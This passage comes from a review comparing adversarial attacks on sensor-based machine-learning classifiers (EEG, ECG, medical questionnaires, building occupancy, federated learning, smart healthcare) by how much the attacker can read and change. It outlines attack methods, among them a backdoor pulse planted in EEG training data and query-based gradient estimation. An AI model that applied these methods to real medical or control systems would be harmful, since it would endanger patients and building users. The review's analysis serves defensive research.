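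With 20 electrodes, for example, changing 5% of the data could mean changing the whole signal from one electrode or a twentieth of the signal from each. An attacker who had tampered with a single electrode could make only the first change. An attack that succeeds by changing a small share of the values therefore might not work for an attacker with access to few channels.

The tailored attacks on brain signals were impractical because they required the complete recording. An attacker can avoid this requirement by tampering with the training data. In the attack from *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020), the attacker hides a pulse in some of the training data so that the model learns to link it with a chosen label. Adding the pulse to a later recording then makes the model predict that label.

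The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) says that with this attack, the attacker no longer has to tailor the change to the recording or the channel, know signals that haven't arrived yet, or know when the recording starts. The attacker used access to the training data instead of reading the signals live. This is therefore a poisoning attack, and it doesn't show how much an attacker who can only change inputs would gain from seeing them.

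In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Han and colleagues fooled a model that reads single-lead electrocardiograms, which have only one channel. An attacker who can read that channel sees the whole input, so the experiment can't compare partial with full observation.

### Small changes to many inputs

Other studies limit the size of each change but not the number of changes. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a system that chooses from 50 survey questions and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. It asks at most eight questions, and normally about four. The model receives only the answers to questions it has asked, so an attacker can observe its whole input by reading a few answers.

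A false early answer could also make the system skip an informative question. To plan this well, the attacker would need to know how the person would answer questions that the system hasn't asked yet. Liu mentions the risk of such steering but measures success only by the final prediction.

The attacker knew the model completely. Liu tried six attack methods with seven limits on how far each answer could be changed, from 0.1 to 2.0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Average success rates ranged from 33% to 65% depending on the method. These averages include the largest limit, which lets an answer move from one end of its scale to the other. Liu acknowledges that someone would easily notice a change in age from 20 to 60. The strongest method succeeded 36.5% of the time at the smallest limit and 91.1% at the largest.

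Liu doesn't report how many answers the attacks changed. Judging from the published distances, the number may have been small, at least for the simplest method, which normally moves every value it changes by the full permitted amount. Its L2 distance averaged 0.905. Changing a single answer by the full amount would produce almost the same distance, averaging 0.886 across the seven limits. Corrections that kept the answers valid may also have reduced the distance.

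These corrections came from 247 medical rules, some of which link one answer to another. For example, a pregnant patient must be female and aged 15 to 50, and a diabetic patient must have raised glucose. An attacker who can change only the pregnancy answer needs to know the person's sex and age to follow the first rule. This is another example of the plausibility mechanism, and it would be easy to test by hiding some answers from the attacker.

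The paper reports that 97.6% of its false answers were clinically plausible, but this figure is the share of attack settings (41 of 42) that passed a check on the range of each answer. Only 35 of the 42 settings preserved the expected correlations between answers, which suggests that making the answers fit together is harder than making each one believable.

Chaudhari, Xiao and Sun (2026) assumed even broader access in *ADS Guard*. They attacked models that use readings such as temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide to work out whether a room is occupied or how full a building is. The attacker knew the model and could change every sensor's reading at each of 20 time steps by up to 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.2 for the building data. The table shows how much accuracy fell under PGD for the least and most affected of five models.

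| Dataset | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| UCI (occupied or empty) | Transformer: 94.9% to 87.8% | Multilayer perceptron: 93.6% to 69.7% |
| Room Occupancy (occupied or empty) | LSTM: 98.7% to 96.9% | Transformer: 99.0% to 77.4% |
| Building59 (low, medium or high) | Convolutional network: 57.8% to 35.6% | Multilayer perceptron: 62.3% to 25.2% |

With the same access and the same size limit, the attacker barely affected one model and severely affected another. The transformer was the least affected model on one dataset and the most affected on another. Such differences, like those between the glucose patients, could easily hide an effect of read access.

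Chaudhari and colleagues call their attack a worst case, because coordinating changes across several kinds of sensor would be difficult. The attack is also unrealistic because it calculates its false readings separately for each of the model's 20-step windows, which overlap, so each reading can appear in up to 20 of them. An attacker who falsifies a live sensor can send each reading only once and has to send the early ones before seeing the later ones.

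### Taking over more parties

Yao and colleagues varied how many parties the attacker controlled in vertical federated learning, where several parties hold different features of the same case. The attacker taps the link between a party and the server, so each extra link lets the attacker both read and change another party's messages.

The attacker still can't read the other parties' messages, which the ranking in a sparse attack would normally require, and relies on queries instead. The attacker adds random noise to the controlled messages, sees how the prediction changes, and estimates the slopes as

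slope ≈ (1 / σn) × the sum of δⱼ × L(η + σδⱼ),

where η is the current perturbation, δⱼ is one of n random disturbances, σ sets their size and L measures how far the prediction is from the attacker's goal. Because the predictions reflect the hidden messages, the estimated slopes are right for the full input, apart from random error.

This takes many queries, and Yao and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 per case. They assume the server accepts repeated submissions because messages sometimes get lost. A person who falsifies a glucose reading every five minutes would not have the chance to resubmit it.

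The attacker also has to learn which links to tap. If there are seven parties and the attacker can tap two links, there are 21 possible pairs. Yao and colleagues treat choosing a pair as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone has to find the best of several options by trying them. The attacker tries different pairs on batches of cases and increasingly favours those that work, while ignoring pairs whose best results fall short of the leading pair's average. They proved that the expected number of rounds spent on a clearly inferior pair stays bounded, however long the attack lasts. In one experiment on images of clothing, the attacker settled on a pair after about 140 rounds.

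Across six datasets, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer succeeded between 38% and 99% of the time. Success rose with the number of links, and attacks on the best set of links succeeded much more often than attacks on the others. On the clothing images, allowing changes larger than 30% of the range of the message's values made almost no difference to the success rate.

The gain from extra links almost certainly comes from being able to alter more messages rather than from observing more of them. The method learns from the server's predictions, and it reads a message only to alter it and keep the change within the limit. It would not use the contents of an additional link that the attacker could read but not change.

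### Proving which attacks are possible

Most attacks search for a false input, and a search can fail only because the method was poor, as in some of the tests on water systems. *Formal Threat Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Control Systems*, by Haque, Rahman and Uluagac, avoids this problem by translating the model into logical rules. A program called a solver then either finds false readings that satisfy all the rules or proves that none exist.

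Their tool, SHChecker, analyses a smart healthcare system that has a disease classifier and an anomaly detector. The attacker's limits become rules too:

- the attacker can change only the sensors within reach
- the attacker can change at most M sensors
- each change must be smaller than a set share of the true reading, such as 10%, 20% or 30%.

If no attack exists, the tool gives the attacker more access and tries again to find the smallest number of sensors that would be enough. In a synthetic system with eight sensors, an attacker had to alter two, heart rate and breathing, to make a patient with high cholesterol appear to be sweating excessively. It took three to make a normal patient appear to have high cholesterol, and four to make a patient with high blood pressure appear to have an abnormal oxygen level. In a dataset of 26 measurements from real surgical patients, an attacker who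 controlled 20 or fewer could not make a normal patient appear to be losing oxygen.

The anomaly detector forced the attacker to change more sensors. For one patient with high cholesterol, changing two sensors was enough to make the classifier report high blood pressure. To evade the detector as well, the attacker had to change four, each by less than 8%. The detector checks every pair of sensors against the combinations that normally occur for the reported condition. Changing one sensor affects every pair it belongs to, so the attacker may have to change others to match.

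In SHChecker, "access" to a sensor means the ability to change it. The solver receives the true value of every sensor, including those the attacker can't change. The results therefore show how many sensors an attacker must change when they can read all of them.

The classifier's rules show why it matters whether an attacker can read the sensors. The classifier is a decision tree whose thresholds appear to refer to familiar vital signs. If blood pressure is above about 140, the tree gives one diagnosis when breathing is fast and glucose is not high, and a different one when breathing and oxygen are normal and the alcohol reading is low. An attacker who can overwrite only blood pressure could send 150 in both cases and get different results. Even with perfect knowledge of the tree, they couldn't predict which result they would get unless they could read the other sensors or guess their values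 well.

A modified SHChecker could measure how many more sensors an attacker has to change when it can't read some of them. The solver would have to find an attack that works for every plausible value of the unread sensors, instead of only their true values. Comparing the results with those of the existing version would give an exact number that doesn't depend on how well the attacker searches. The calculation would be harder, though, and the existing version already takes just over five minutes with 30 measurements.

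### The studies compared

The table lists what each attacker could read and change. Success means different things in different rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Study | Channels or values read | Channels or values changed | Size limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, digits | All 784 pixels | About 32 pixels on average | Up to the full range of a pixel | 97% success |
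| Sun and colleagues, patient records | All 912 values | About 27 values | 0.15 of a measurement's range | Over half of predicted survivors reclassified |
| Feng and colleagues, brain signals | Whole recording | 5% of the data | Not given in the later summary | Accuracy down 77.02% on average |
| Liu, questionnaires | All answers the model uses | Not reported | 5% to 100% of an answer's range | 36.5% to 91.1% success with the strongest method |
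| Chaudhari and colleagues, buildings | All sensors | Any or all sensors | 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations | Accuracy down 2 to 37 percentage points under PGD |
| Yao and colleagues, federated learning | Only the parties under attack | The same parties, such as 2 of 7 | A set share of the range of the message's values | 38% to 99% success for a chosen wrong answer |
| Haque and colleagues, smart healthcare | All 8 sensors | 2 to 4 sensors for three example goals | A set share of the true reading | Solver finds an attack or proves there is none |
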